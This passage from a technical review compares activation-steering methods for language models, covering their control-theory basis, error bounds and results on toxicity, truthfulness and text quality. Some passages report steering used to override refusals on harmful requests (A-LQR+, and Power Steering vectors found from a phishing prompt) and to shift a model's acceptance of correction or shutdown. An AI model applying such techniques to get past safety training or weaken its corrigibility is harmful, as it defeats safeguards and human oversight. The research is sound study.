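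The correction does not push along vₖ itself because the measurement is taken before layer k and the push is added after it. A missing amount αₖvₖ before the layer would have become about αₖAₖvₖ after it. If Q_N and R are q and r times the identity matrix, the last gain is Aₖ multiplied by q/(q + r), so the correction adds that fraction of αₖAₖvₖ.

A-LQR can choose a longer push than it needs to strengthen the feature by a given amount. Take a last layer with A = diag(4, 0.5), feature direction (0.71, 0.71) both before and after the layer, q = r = 1, and a shortfall of 1. The push is (1.41, 0.18), which raises the feature by 1.13. A push along the feature direction at the layer's output could be about a fifth shorter and produce the same rise. A-LQR's push is longer because the final weight, Q_N, is an identity matrix, which penalises deviations in every direction, not only along the feature.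 Setting Q_N = vvᵀ, where v is the feature direction at the output, would penalise only the feature error, and the last push would then lie along v. Skifstad and colleagues use a multiple of the identity for Q_N, so their claim that the method minimises intervention depends on this choice of cost.

### Fixed gains and live feedback

Because A-LQR reuses one Jacobian per layer for every prompt, it can calculate the gains once, in advance. Repeating the calculation at every token would be impractical. For a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, Skifstad and colleagues report that calculating the layer Jacobians directly took about 13 gigabytes of memory on top of the model, and a more memory-efficient method took about 4. The Riccati recursion takes time proportional to the number of layers times the cube of the activation's length. *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge*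 separately supports linear models of this kind, with evidence that small ones capture the layer dynamics increasingly well as language models grow.

The remaining feedback in A-LQR is the measurement of vₖ·zₖ, which it repeats at each layer for each new token. This measurement is useful only when the model deviates from the linear plan, because otherwise the controller could calculate every push from the starting activation. With two doubling layers and a starting deviation of 1, the planned pushes are −1.33 and −0.67, which should leave a deviation of 0.67. If the first layer actually multiplies the deviation by 2.5, keeping the planned pushes would leave 1.67, while measuring again before the second push would leave 1.17. Feedback halves the extra error in this example but cannot remove it, because the gains still come from the inaccurate linear model.

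Reusing the gains also makes much of the run-time overhead avoidable. A-LQR stores a full matrix Kₖ for every layer, which takes about 2 gigabytes for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and it slowed generation with Llama-3-8B from about 47 to 34 tokens per second on a consumer graphics card. But the formula for the push uses Kₖ only in the product Kₖvₖ, which does not change during generation. Storing vₖ and Kₖvₖ instead would take about a megabyte, and each push would then need one inner product and one scaled addition, which is little more computation than ordinary activation addition.

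### What the plan leaves out

A-LQR plans corrections for the last token at each layer and holds the earlier tokens fixed. This causes no error within a single pass, because tokens in these models cannot attend to later ones, so correcting the last token cannot change the earlier ones. However, attention still brings information from those uncorrected tokens into the last token.

Steering every token position seems to have mattered when Skifstad and colleagues used A-LQR to override refusals. They tested it on 104 harmful requests that Gemma-2-9B had originally refused. With A-LQR, the model gave no recognisable refusals, but it complied with only 14 per cent of the requests. In the other cases it avoided the request without openly declining, which they call "benign non-refusal". A variant called A-LQR+, which applies the same gains at every token position, raised compliance to 77 per cent.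 In their earlier tests on other behaviours, steering all positions had brought only marginal improvements and had made the text worse.

The plan also covers only the current forward pass. Later tokens attend to the steered activations of earlier ones, so part of each push carries over. *Right Token, Right Time* (2026) models such effects with one number for how much alignment with the target persists from one token to the next and another for how much a push adds. In a model of this kind, if 90 per cent persists and a constant push adds 0.1 at every token, the total effect approaches 1, ten times that of a single push.

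A-LQR would partly correct for this, since it measures the feature again at each token and pushes less when some of the effect is already there. But *Right Token, Right Time* points out that feedback from one token to the next can oscillate or drift. It derives a condition on the controller's gains that keeps its linear model stable, though this is not a worst-case guarantee for the full decoding process. Skifstad and colleagues suggest treating the random choice of tokens as a disturbance in a longer plan, but the published method does not do this. The 2026 survey *When control meets large language models* also lists the long-horizon stability of feedback controllers as a problem for future work.

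### What the error bound covers

The abstract of the version that Skifstad and colleagues presented at ICML describes their error bounds as "enabling formal guarantees on steering performance". The main bound limits how far an activation can stray from a reference path, here the average benign activation z̄ₖ at each layer. If δzₖ now stands for the distance from that path, then

‖δzₖ‖ ≤ ‖Φ(k, 1)‖ ‖δz₁‖ + Σᵢ ‖Φ(k, i+1)‖ (‖εᵢ‖ + ½Lᵢ‖δzᵢ‖²)

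where the sum runs over the layers before k, and

Φ(k, j) = (Aₖ₋₁ − Kₖ₋₁) ⋯ (Aⱼ − Kⱼ)

describes what the controlled layers do to a deviation between layers j and k, with Φ(k, k) the identity. In words, the deviation at layer k is at most the starting deviation, as transformed by the controlled layers, plus the new errors from each layer, transformed by the layers after it. The term εᵢ arises because an average of activations is not a path that the model follows. Running layer i on the average benign activation does not give exactly the average at the next layer. The last term is the earlier limit on the linear prediction's error, with a separate L for each layer.

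Multiplying by the feature direction turns this into a limit on the error in feature strength:

|vₖ·zₖ − βₖ*| ≤ |vₖᵀΦ(k, 1)δz₁| + Σᵢ ‖vₖᵀΦ(k, i+1)‖ (‖εᵢ‖ + ½Lᵢ‖δzᵢ‖²)

If the controlled layers shrink deviations, earlier errors fade. In the scalar example with a gain of 1.5, each layer halves the deviation, so a new error of 0.1 at every layer adds up to at most 0.2. Curvature can counteract this shrinking. With L = 0.5, a deviation of x becomes at most 0.5x + 0.25x², which is smaller than x only if x is below 2. A deviation of 1 shrinks to at most 0.75, but the bound for a deviation of 3 is 3.75. The bound is therefore informative for activations that start near the reference path and may be much less informative for distant ones.

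More seriously, the theorem assumes a different controller. Its push is −Kₖ times the whole deviation from the reference path, whereas A-LQR responds only to the part along vₖ. Suppose vₖ is (1, 0) at two successive layers and A has rows (1, 2) and (0, 1). A deviation of (0, 1) has no component along vₖ, so A-LQR makes no correction, but the layer turns it into (2, 1), with a feature error of 2. If R and the final weight are both the identity, the theorem's controller would have pushed immediately, leaving (1, 0.5).

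That controller pulls the entire activation towards one average, including whatever distinguishes a question about cooking from one about law. The method as used corrects only the feature, which preserves more of the prompt's content, but the proof does not cover this version.

The bound on feature strength also assumes that the reference path is already at the setpoint. The average benign activation has a fixed feature strength at each layer, while the setpoint changes with λ, so at most one value of λ per layer can satisfy this assumption. For any other value, the bound must include the difference |vₖ·z̄ₖ − βₖ*|, which grows as λ moves further from the matching value. This extra term may be large under strong steering, where a guarantee would be most useful.

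The constants Lᵢ are also only estimates. For each layer, Skifstad and colleagues took the largest value implied by the linearisation errors in their sample runs. On Gemma-2-2B, the errors stayed below the resulting bound at every layer in ten runs, and results were similar on two other models. This is encouraging evidence about typical prompts, but the true maximum may be higher than any value in the sample. If all runs come from the same distribution, the probability that a new run exceeds the largest of N earlier values is about 1/(N + 1) at each layer, or about 1 per cent for N = 100. Jailbreak prompts come from a different distribution, and their larger linearisation errors made the bound looser, although the measured tracking stayed stable.

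Even an exact bound would apply only to the number vₖ·zₖ, not to the text. For example, steering in the refusal experiment removed the refusals without producing compliance. Skifstad and colleagues suggest that the model represents "not refusing" and "complying" in related but different ways. A controller could hold a feature exactly at its setpoint and still fail to produce the intended behaviour if it is the wrong feature.

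### PID Steering: feedback without a model of the layers

LQR needs a model of the system it controls. Much of industry uses a simpler controller that reacts to the error, its accumulated past and its rate of change. These are the proportional, integral and derivative terms of a PID controller. Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, apply this idea across a model's layers. If r(k) is the difference of means at layer k, their steering vector there is

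u(k) = K_p r(k) + K_i Σⱼ r(j) + K_d (r(k) − r(k−1))

where the sum runs over the earlier layers and the three gains are ordinary numbers. With K_i = K_d = 0 this is activation addition with a scaled difference of means, so they interpret activation addition as proportional control.

Proportional control typically leaves a lasting error. Nguyen and colleagues write the average error between the two sets of prompts as

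e(k+1) = Ā(k)(e(k) − u(k)) + w(k)

where Ā(k) is an average layer Jacobian and w(k) collects what that average misses. As a scalar example, take Ā = 1, a constant disturbance w = 0.1 and K_p = 0.5. The error settles where e = 0.5e + 0.1, at 0.2. Raising K_p to 1 only lowers it to 0.1.

The integral term removes this offset because it keeps growing until it cancels the disturbance. With K_i = 0.1 and a starting error of 1, the error in the example crosses zero at the fourth layer, falls to −0.16 at the seventh and then returns towards zero. The derivative term is meant to reduce this overshoot. Nguyen and colleagues observed the same pattern in a randomly initialised 150-layer model and in Qwen2.5-3B, but they plotted only the error's component along its initial direction, so a value near zero does not rule out errors in other directions.

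Nguyen and colleagues use the average Jacobian in their stability analysis but not in the steering vector. PID Steering therefore doesn't need the model's derivatives, but it cannot adjust a push for how the next layers will transform it. The user sets the gains by experiment, and Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that analysing one gain at a time may miss the best combination.

The PID Steering paper describes its design as closed-loop, while Skifstad and colleagues call it effectively open-loop. Both descriptions make sense. The sequential version of PID Steering calculates each layer's vector from activations that already include the steering at earlier layers, so there is feedback while the vectors are being constructed. But those activations come from the training prompts. With activation addition, a new prompt receives the same vectors however much of the feature it already contains.

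Skifstad and colleagues built a PID controller to separate the value of live feedback from the value of planning. The controller uses A-LQR's setpoint and measures vₖ·zₖ during generation. It reduced toxicity slightly more than A-LQR at low λ, while A-LQR kept the text coherent at higher λ. They suggest that planning matters little when the target is easy to reach. The comparison also suggests that some of A-LQR's success comes from measuring the feature, which requires no Jacobian.

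### ODESteer: many small steps at one layer

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *ODESteer*, also describe steering as a dynamical system, but their "time" has nothing to do with layers. They start from activation addition at a single layer, z′ = z + Tv(z), where the direction v may depend on the activation. This is one step of Euler's method for the differential equation

dz/dt = v(z)

Euler's method approximates a curve with a series of straight steps, each taken in the curve's current direction. The variable t measures how much steering the activation has received so far, and T is the total. ODESteer divides T into ten steps and recalculates the direction after each one. If the direction never changes, as in CAA, the ten steps add up to the same change as a single step of size T, so dividing T only helps when the direction v depends on the activation z.

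To obtain a direction that changes, Zhao and colleagues train a classifier on activations from good and bad examples, such as truthful and untruthful answers. It estimates

b(z) = log(p₊(z)/p₋(z)) = wᵀψ(z) + c

where p₊ and p₋ are the probability densities of the two kinds of activation, and ψ converts an activation into 8,000 features that include products of its entries. In control theory, b is a barrier function, which is positive in the desired region and negative outside it. ODESteer moves along its gradient, scaled to length 1:

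v(z) = J_ψ(z)ᵀw / ‖J_ψ(z)ᵀw‖

The Jacobian in this formula is of the classifier's features, not of a language model layer. The formula gives the direction in which an activation looks more like the good examples, but it doesn't account for how later layers will respond. If both densities are normal with identity covariance, the gradient before scaling is the difference of their means, so CAA's steering vector is a special case, apart from its length.

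Zhao and colleagues prove that b increases along the exact path almost everywhere, and they observed this for 100 activations from untruthful answers. They also cite a result from control theory under which the activation must eventually enter the desired region and stay there. They call their version of this result simplified, and an increasing b does not guarantee that outcome by itself, because a function such as −e⁻ᵗ can increase forever without reaching zero. ODESteer also stops after ten steps, so a guarantee about what eventually happens may not apply to the activation it produces.

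Their ablation suggests that using a nonlinear classifier matters more than updating the steering direction. In Mistral-7B, a linear classifier scored 46.4 on truthful and informative answers, while the nonlinear one scored 58.1 with a single step and 59.9 with ten. Most of the improvement therefore came from choosing a direction that suits the current activation, and only about an eighth came from updating that direction between steps.

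The barrier function also does not keep an activation close to those the model usually produces. It compares two densities, so it can be high where both are tiny, as long as the bad examples are even less likely there than the good ones. In the case of normal distributions above, it rises without limit along the difference of means, far beyond any activation in either set.

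## Strength and text quality compared with activation addition

Any steering method can avoid damaging the text if it steers weakly enough. A test can show that Jacobian-based steering preserves quality better than activation addition only if it compares the two at the same change in behaviour or over a range of strengths. The main published tests mostly report each method at a single strength, and their quality measures miss different kinds of damage.

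### What the quality measures catch and miss

Perplexity requires a second, unsteered language model to read the text. If this reference model gives the i-th of N tokens the probability pᵢ, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σᵢ log pᵢ)

A text whose tokens all have probability 0.1 has a perplexity of 10. Garbled text has a high perplexity because the reference model gives its words low probabilities. Repetition can lower perplexity. If a text begins with 20 tokens of probability 0.1 and then repeats a word 80 times, with probability 0.9 each time, its perplexity is only about 1.7. Perplexity can also rise without any loss of quality, since a polite continuation of an abusive prompt may be less probable than an abusive one.

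Diversity scores detect repetition. Dist-n is the number of different sequences of n words in a text divided by the total number of such sequences. "The cat saw the cat" contains four pairs of neighbouring words, three of them different, so its Dist-2 is 0.75. A long text that repeats one phrase scores close to 0. A high score doesn't mean that the text makes sense, because a random list of words scores close to 1.

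A test needs both perplexity and Dist-2 because one score can improve while the other worsens. This happened with S-PID, the feedback controller that Skifstad and colleagues built without Jacobians. In Qwen-2.5-3B, S-PID improved Dist-2 from 0.67 to 0.84 but raised perplexity from 9 to 376. In Llama-3.1-70B, it improved perplexity from 7.65 to 6.66, but Dist-2 fell from 0.77 to 0.61.

MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many academic and professional subjects, with four options per question, so guessing gives about 25 per cent. A lower score shows that steering has damaged abilities unrelated to its target. But the model only has to choose a letter, so an unchanged score is weak evidence about the quality of longer text. The score can also stay high when reasoning has suffered, as happened when Gurnee and colleagues suppressed J-lens vectors.

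A model can avoid saying anything false by not answering, so a common score in tests of truthfulness multiplies the percentage of truthful answers by the percentage of informative ones. In Llama-3.2-1B, ActAdd raised truthfulness from 42 to 62 per cent but lowered informativeness from 95 to 54 per cent, so the combined score fell from 40 to 33. Nonsense also scores badly on informativeness, but a clumsy or repetitive answer can still be informative.

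Sampling settings can prevent all of these measures from detecting damage to the text. In their main tests, Skifstad and colleagues sampled only from the most likely tokens that together held 30 per cent of the probability, which makes stray words rare. They also penalised tokens that had already appeared, which discourages loops. The same steering might look worse under looser settings.

### How activation addition trades quality for control

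Unlike these measures, summarisation allows a text to be checked against its source, and it provides some of the most detailed evidence on how activation addition harms text quality. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) steered 13 Llama, Qwen and Gemma models while they summarised conversations, news articles and scientific papers. The study appeared in the Findings of EACL 2026, a computational linguistics conference.

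For each property, such as sentiment or readability, the researchers computed a steering vector as CAA does, by taking a difference of means from 100 contrasting examples. They added it at middle to late layers with strengths between −5 and 5. They measured perplexity, Dist-2, and how closely each summary matched a reference summary in wording and meaning.

Steering changed topic, sentiment and readability effectively, but strengths beyond 2 in either direction substantially damaged the summaries. At first, the model invented facts that suited the steering, such as pleasant events that the article never mentioned. With stronger steering, it repeated words associated with the target. Perplexity and diversity scores can detect the repetition, but both could miss a fluent invention. Sentiment steering produced more inventions than readability steering, presumably because sentiment depends more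 on what a summary reports.

The usable range of steering strengths also depended on the target. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, similarity to the reference summaries was stable when steering sentiment at strengths between −1.5 and 1.5, but fell sharply when steering toxicity beyond a strength of 1. Toxic text appeared only from a strength of about 2, after quality had already fallen. Braun and colleagues attribute this to safety training. Larger models tolerated strong steering better than smaller ones.

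The study also tested prompting the model for the desired output. Prompting had a negligible effect on text quality. In a 1-billion-parameter Llama model summarising news, asking for an optimistic summary raised the average sentiment score from −0.08 to 0.27. Steering raised it to 0.20 at strength 1 and 0.79 at strength 2. In larger models, prompting and steering gave similar control. Combining them allowed weaker steering. A 12-billion-parameter Gemma model given the prompt reached a sentiment score of about 0.5 at a third of the steering strength it needed without the prompt. At high strengths, the combination also damaged the text.

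Braun and colleagues then made the steering conditional. Before each token, they measured how far the activation already was towards the target, and did not steer if it was beyond that of the average positive example. This reduced the damage but also weakened control.

### A-LQR's toxicity test

Skifstad and colleagues gave each model 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings, and repeated the test five times. They used a classifier based on the language model RoBERTa to count toxic continuations, which could be up to 100 tokens long, and Mistral 7B to measure the perplexity of the prompt and continuation together. They obtained the feature direction by contrasting prompts rated at most 0.1 for toxicity with prompts rated at least 0.8.

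The table compares A-LQR with ActAdd and with Mean-AcT, another additive method, which shifts activations by a difference of means at each layer.

| Model | Steering | Toxic continuations | MMLU | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-2B | None | 4.16% | 54.54 | 8.95 |
| Gemma-2-2B | ActAdd | 1.10% | 35.78 | 11.42 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Mean-AcT | 0.50% | 54.62 | 8.70 |
| Gemma-2-2B | A-LQR | 0.18% | 53.56 | 12.26 |
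| Llama-3-8B | None | 5.14% | 66.04 | 6.74 |
| Llama-3-8B | ActAdd | 0.56% | 47.76 | 12.56 |
| Llama-3-8B | Mean-AcT | 0.72% | 66.08 | 7.92 |
| Llama-3-8B | A-LQR | 0.12% | 67.08 | 8.35 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | None | 3.26% | 79.40 | 8.30 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | ActAdd | 0.16% | 61.16 | 10.81 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | Mean-AcT | 3.64% | 78.46 | 10.03 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | A-LQR | 0.12% | 78.52 | 9.01 |

On Gemma-2-2B, A-LQR reduced toxicity more than ActAdd and lowered the MMLU score far less, but it raised perplexity by 37 per cent over the unsteered model, compared with 28 per cent for ActAdd. Diversity hardly changed, with a Dist-2 of 0.68 for A-LQR, 0.64 for ActAdd and 0.67 without steering. So on this model, the smallest in the table, the claim that A-LQR preserves quality better than ActAdd holds for MMLU but not for perplexity. On the two larger models, A-LQR did better than ActAdd on both measures.

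The toxicity figures are also less precise than they look. With 1,000 prompts, 0.18 per cent is about two continuations per run. ActAdd's average of 1.10 per cent on Gemma-2-2B has a reported spread of 1.80, so its effect varied greatly between runs. On Qwen-2.5-14B, the two methods left practically the same number of toxic continuations, 1.6 and 1.2 per thousand.

Mean-AcT makes the case against activation addition look weaker. On Gemma-2-2B, it cut toxicity to 0.50 per cent with no loss in MMLU and slightly lower perplexity than the unsteered model. Across the six models on which Skifstad and colleagues tested both additive methods, ActAdd lowered MMLU scores by 9 to 19 points, while Mean-AcT lowered them by less than one. The large drop therefore seems to come from how ActAdd adds its vector, rather than from adding a vector at all.

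Mean-AcT was unreliable. It did not reduce toxicity at all on Qwen-2.5-14B, and on Llama-3.2-1B it raised perplexity from 9 to 32 and cut Dist-2 from 0.65 to 0.30. A-LQR reduced toxicity on every model, and this consistency is a better argument for it than its lead over ActAdd on any one model. Its smallest reduction was fivefold, on Llama-3.1-70B, where toxicity fell from 5.64 to 1.12 per cent and perplexity rose only from 7.65 to 7.89. On Qwen-2.5-32B, toxicity fell from 3.72 to 0.22 per cent with no drop in MMLU.

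Text quality fell most in Qwen-2.5-3B, where A-LQR raised perplexity from 9 to 22. Skifstad and colleagues could not explain this increase, and they saw nothing similar in Gemma-2-2B or the larger Qwen models. When they used the same feature direction on comments from a second dataset, Jigsaw, perplexity in Qwen-2.5-3B rose by only 13 per cent, from 17.20 to 19.47, while toxicity fell from 5.92 to 0.58 per cent. The reduction in toxicity therefore carries over to other prompts, but on Jigsaw the researchers compared A-LQR only with the unsteered model.

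The way the researchers chose steering strengths limits what these numbers can show. They describe perplexity and MMLU as "blind" measures, meaning that they did not use them for tuning, but they also say that they report each method's largest fall in toxicity that kept perplexity within an acceptable margin of the unsteered model's. Perplexity therefore influenced which results appear in the table, and a method that reached the margin early was reported at a lower strength. The toxicity figures are a reasonable comparison of how much each method can reduce toxicity at tolerable text quality, though the margin cannot have been strict if S-PID's perplexity of 376 fell within it. They do not show how fluent A-LQR's text would be at the same toxicity as ActAdd's.

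Even if A-LQR clearly outperformed ActAdd, that would not show what the Jacobians contribute, because A-LQR also steers at every layer and adjusts each intervention based on a measurement.

### Truthfulness and the cost to knowledge

The second test used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Two fine-tuned models judged whether each written answer was truthful and whether it was informative. Skifstad and colleagues kept the cost settings they had tuned for toxicity. The results for Qwen-2.5-14B include ODESteer, which follows the gradient of a classifier at one layer and uses no layer Jacobians.

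| Steering | Truthful | Informative | Combined score | MMLU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 55.15% | 96.40% | 53.17 | 78.80 |
| ActAdd | 62.04% | 90.28% | 55.85 | 60.98 |
| ODESteer | 75.03% | 95.37% | 71.56 | 78.08 |
| S-PID | 63.55% | 96.74% | 61.48 | 75.90 |
| A-LQR | 80.81% | 94.39% | 76.28 | 71.66 |

On Qwen-2.5-32B, A-LQR gave the largest gain, raising the combined score from 55 to 85, and kept its answers informative, but it lowered MMLU from 82.83 to 75.40. ODESteer achieved about four-fifths of that gain and lost less than one point on MMLU. A-LQR lowered MMLU by about 3 points on Gemma-2-2B and did not lower it on Llama-3-8B, where the combined score rose from 46 to 64.

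The largest losses therefore came with the largest gains, the same tradeoff between control and quality that activation addition faces. ActAdd still did worse than A-LQR on Qwen-2.5-14B, with a smaller gain and an MMLU loss of 18 points. A-LQR had no comparable loss on this model in the toxicity test, so the loss may depend on the feature being steered. Truthfulness and answering knowledge questions both involve judging what is true, so steering strongly for truthfulness could plausibly impair answers to knowledge questions.

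The gains in truthfulness may also be larger than they would be on new questions, because the researchers built the feature direction from TruthfulQA's multiple-choice version and tested it on the open-ended version, which covers the same questions. The other methods that learn from contrasting examples used the same data, so the overlap probably affects the size of the gains more than the ranking of the methods.

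### What the Jacobian adds to feedback

Comparing A-LQR with S-PID comes closest to isolating the Jacobian's contribution, because S-PID uses the same setpoint and live measurement but does not plan ahead. The two methods also run at nearly the same speed.

In the main toxicity test, A-LQR did better than S-PID on the smaller models. On Llama-3.2-1B, both methods reduced toxicity to 0.04 per cent, but perplexity was 12 with A-LQR and 192 with S-PID. On Llama-3-8B, toxicity was 0.12 per cent with A-LQR and 0.66 per cent with S-PID, at similar perplexities. On Gemma-2-9B, toxicity was 0.14 per cent with A-LQR and 0.20 per cent with S-PID, but S-PID had the lower perplexity (8.77 against 9.91). On Qwen-2.5-32B, the two methods were almost equal on every measure.

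An appendix to the paper compares the two controllers over a range of strengths, using only highly toxic prompts. At λ = 2, a high target strength, S-PID reduced toxicity to below 1 per cent on all six models, but the text became incoherent on most of them. A-LQR reduced toxicity to between 2.4 and 4.2 per cent at that setting, and its text stayed varied.

Comparing the methods at the same λ is misleading, however, because they don't follow the target equally closely. A-LQR normally stops short of the setpoint, while S-PID's integral term keeps pushing towards it. Part of A-LQR's tolerance of high settings may simply be that it pushes less hard. A fairer comparison picks settings at which the two methods leave similar amounts of toxicity:

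| Model (Dist-2 without steering) | S-PID: toxicity, Dist-2 | A-LQR: toxicity, Dist-2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B (0.66), moderate steering | 7.0%, 0.60 | 6.9%, 0.54 |
| Llama-3.2-1B (0.66), strong steering | 1.0%, 0.40 | 0.8%, 0.48 |
| Gemma-2-2B (0.62) | 0.4%, 0.58 | 1.0%, 0.56 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B (0.63) | 4.7%, 0.58 | 4.2%, 0.63 |
| Llama-3-8B (0.69) | 2.7%, 0.54 | 1.3%, 0.55 |
| Gemma-2-9B (0.65) | 1.0%, 0.63 | 1.5%, 0.56 |
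| Qwen-2.5-14B (0.76) | 0.0%, 0.67 | 0.0%, 0.76 |

A-LQR did better on both Qwen models and on Llama-3-8B, while S-PID did better on both Gemma models. On Llama-3.2-1B, S-PID kept the text more varied under moderate steering, and A-LQR did so under strong steering. The Llama-3.2-1B result fits Skifstad and colleagues' suggestion that planning helps most when the target is hard to reach, but the Gemma results do not. The appendix gives no perplexities for these runs, so some of the varied text from S-PID could be nonsense like the text it produced in Qwen-2.5-3B.

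The refusal test gave a similar result. A-LQR got two models to comply with more of the 104 harmful requests than S-PID did, and three models to comply with fewer. On three of the five models, the difference was only two requests.

The Jacobian therefore seems to help in the worst cases, where a small model would otherwise collapse, but it does not improve results consistently. This conclusion is tentative because S-PID also differs from A-LQR in its integral and derivative terms. A cleaner test would replace every Jacobian in A-LQR with the identity matrix and leave the rest of the method unchanged. If the cost matrices were multiples of the identity, each gain would then be a single number and each push would lie along the feature direction.

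A-LQR also trades text quality for steering strength, so the user still has to decide how much damage to accept. When the researchers raised the penalty for missing the target along the way, toxicity fell to zero at λ = 2.5, but the text soon became incoherent. They list sensitivity to these settings as a limitation.

### Power Steering, CAA and MELBO

Ayyub compared Power Steering with CAA and MELBO by using each to try to change how often Qwen3-14B accepted correction or shutdown. He took 60 multiple-choice prompts from each of two datasets, one about corrigibility and one about survival instinct, and steered at strengths between −25 and 25. Power Steering and MELBO each computed 12 vectors from a single prompt, while CAA computed one vector from 150 prompts.

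Power Steering changed the answers about as much as MELBO, and both changed them more than CAA. But at large strengths, Power Steering and MELBO often left the model without a clear choice between A and B, usually more so when steering in one direction than in the other. With CAA, the model chose an answer at every strength tested. Every method worked better on the corrigibility prompts than on the survival prompts. Even when a method shifted the average, the model still favored the unintended answer on many individual prompts. A variant of Power Steering that combined 32 prompts from both datasets did no better than the one-prompt version.

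The design favours the layer-to-layer methods in two ways. Ayyub chose the best of their 12 vectors by how much each moved the answers on the evaluation prompts, whereas CAA had a single candidate. He also steered at layer 7 with Power Steering and MELBO but at layer 22 with CAA. Activations grow with depth, so a vector of the same length disturbs them proportionally more at layer 7. This difference alone might explain why the layer-to-layer methods steered more strongly and produced more unclear answers.

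The data would allow a comparison of the share of unclear answers at settings where both methods change equally many choices. If Power Steering still produced more unclear answers, it would be the more damaging method. Otherwise, CAA's lower share in the test would only reflect weaker steering. The test shows that Power Steering gives more control, but gives no reason to think it preserves text quality better.

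In the version they presented at ICML, Ayyub and Strand extended the comparison to seven evaluations of advanced AI risks. They measured the difference between the logits of the two answers and used a language model to judge the behaviour in sampled responses. Power Steering and MELBO again steered more strongly than CAA, and their vectors transferred better between evaluations. These results make it less likely that the earlier result was specific to corrigibility.

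MELBO had a modest advantage over Power Steering in the sampled responses, but not in the logits. A logit difference covers only the first token, so it can miss changes in the rest of the answer. The ranking based on sampled responses therefore matters more to someone who wants to use the vectors. Ayyub and Strand used Power Steering to search every pair of layers with a single phishing prompt and found vectors that overrode refusals in some, but not all, other categories of harmful request.

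### Methods that do not use layer Jacobians

If damage comes from activations unlike those the model normally produces, a more direct remedy is to limit how unusual a steered activation can be. Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *In-Distribution Steering*, do this with a difference-of-means vector v and a strength that changes with the activation. They first describe activations by the principal components that account for 40 per cent of their variance. In this smaller space, they measure how far an activation x lies from the examples that show the target behaviour:

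d(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ))

where μ is the mean of those examples and Σ their covariance matrix. In-Distribution Steering, or IDS, sets a limit on d that 95 per cent of the examples meet, and then uses the largest α for which h + αv stays within it. Because the limit is quadratic in α, the method can calculate the answer directly. If no multiple of v reaches the permitted region, it uses the one that comes closest.

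For example, if the target activations have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1 along one dimension, the region runs from about 3 to 7. IDS moves every activation to the far edge, 7, so it steers as strongly as the limit allows, whereas A-LQR is designed to make small changes. The limit also does not cover the components that hold the other 60 per cent of the variance, so an activation can fall within it and still be unusual.

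Vogels and colleagues tested IDS on six models with three kinds of open-ended prompt, and compared it with CAA at strengths 1 and 1.5. On average, IDS corrected 43 to 64 per cent of the responses that had lacked the wanted behaviour, depending on the model, while CAA at strength 1 corrected 26 to 41 per cent. CAA's text had slightly lower perplexity on all six models, by 0.15 to 0.67.

The test covers only two strengths of CAA, so it is not clear how well CAA would do at its best strength. On the refusal prompts, CAA at strength 1 did slightly better than IDS on the three smallest models, again with lower perplexity. But the range of strengths at which CAA works well could be narrow. On Llama-3.2-1B, raising the strength from 1 to 1.5 reduced the share of corrected refusal responses from 73 to 5 per cent. If the range is that narrow, a strength that adapts to each activation would be valuable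 even if it never beat the best fixed strength.

In the same test, Vogels and colleagues also compared IDS with MERA, which measures how far an activation falls short of a threshold along v and adds the difference. This is the same minimum push that A-LQR starts from, except that MERA never pushes backwards. MERA's text quality collapsed on the refusal prompts in several models, with a perplexity of 28 on Llama-3.1-8B against 5 for IDS. Vogels and colleagues had set MERA's threshold on a spam-filtering dataset, which may explain the failure, since measuring the feature protects the text only if the target is reasonable.

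Flow-based steering learns from data how to change an activation. In *Beyond Steering Vector*, Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained a small network, FLAS, that takes an activation and a written description of a concept and computes which way to move the activation. It moves the activation in three steps at one layer, recalculating the direction each time. FLAS needs no Jacobian when it runs, but training passes the error in the model's predicted words back through all the later layers, so their derivatives shape what FLAS learns.

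The researchers used AxBench, a benchmark in which a language model rates each response from 0 to 2 for including the concept (C), following the instruction (I) and fluency (F). The final score is the harmonic mean:

3/(1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

A fluent response full of the concept scores 0 if it ignores the instruction, so strong steering cannot make up for broken text. On Gemma-2-2B, FLAS scored 1.015 on concepts it had not seen in training, compared with 0.762 for prompting. A difference-of-means vector scored 0.178, even though it had training examples for the concepts it was tested on. On Gemma-2-9B, FLAS's lead over prompting nearly disappeared, with scores of 1.113 and 1.091.

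Jin and colleagues also varied the strength on Gemma-2-9B. The difference-of-means vector and two other methods collapsed at high strengths, while text steered with FLAS included more of the concept and still scored well for fluency and following instructions. Advocates of Jacobian-based steering hope for this pattern, but FLAS achieves it by training on up to 16,000 concepts rather than by modeling the layers. A-LQR needs only contrasting prompts and precomputed Jacobians, so it is much easier to apply to a new model.

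Neither study includes A-LQR or Power Steering, and scores from different studies cannot be used to compare them with the methods that were tested. IDS and A-LQR were tested on different prompts, so their perplexities are not comparable. AxBench penalises failure to follow instructions, which A-LQR's toxicity test did not measure. Skifstad and colleagues also did not test prompting, although it outperformed additive vectors on AxBench and had little effect on quality in the summarisation study.

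ODESteer is the closest comparison, since it also moves an activation in several steps along a changing direction. In the toxicity test on Llama-3-8B, it left 0.70 per cent of continuations toxic, with a perplexity of 8.72 and an MMLU score of 58.62. A-LQR did better on all three measures, with 0.12 per cent, 8.35 and 67.08. On Qwen-2.5-14B, A-LQR again had lower toxicity and perplexity, but its MMLU score was about a point lower. In the truthfulness test on that model, ODESteer reduced the model's knowledge much less than A-LQR did, so neither method is better overall in these results.

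## Limits for controlling model behaviour safely

The toxicity and truthfulness tests measure average scores on prompts that mostly resemble those used to set up the steering. A safety control has to work on inputs that nobody has tested, without weakening the model's other safeguards.

### From a measured feature to a behaviour

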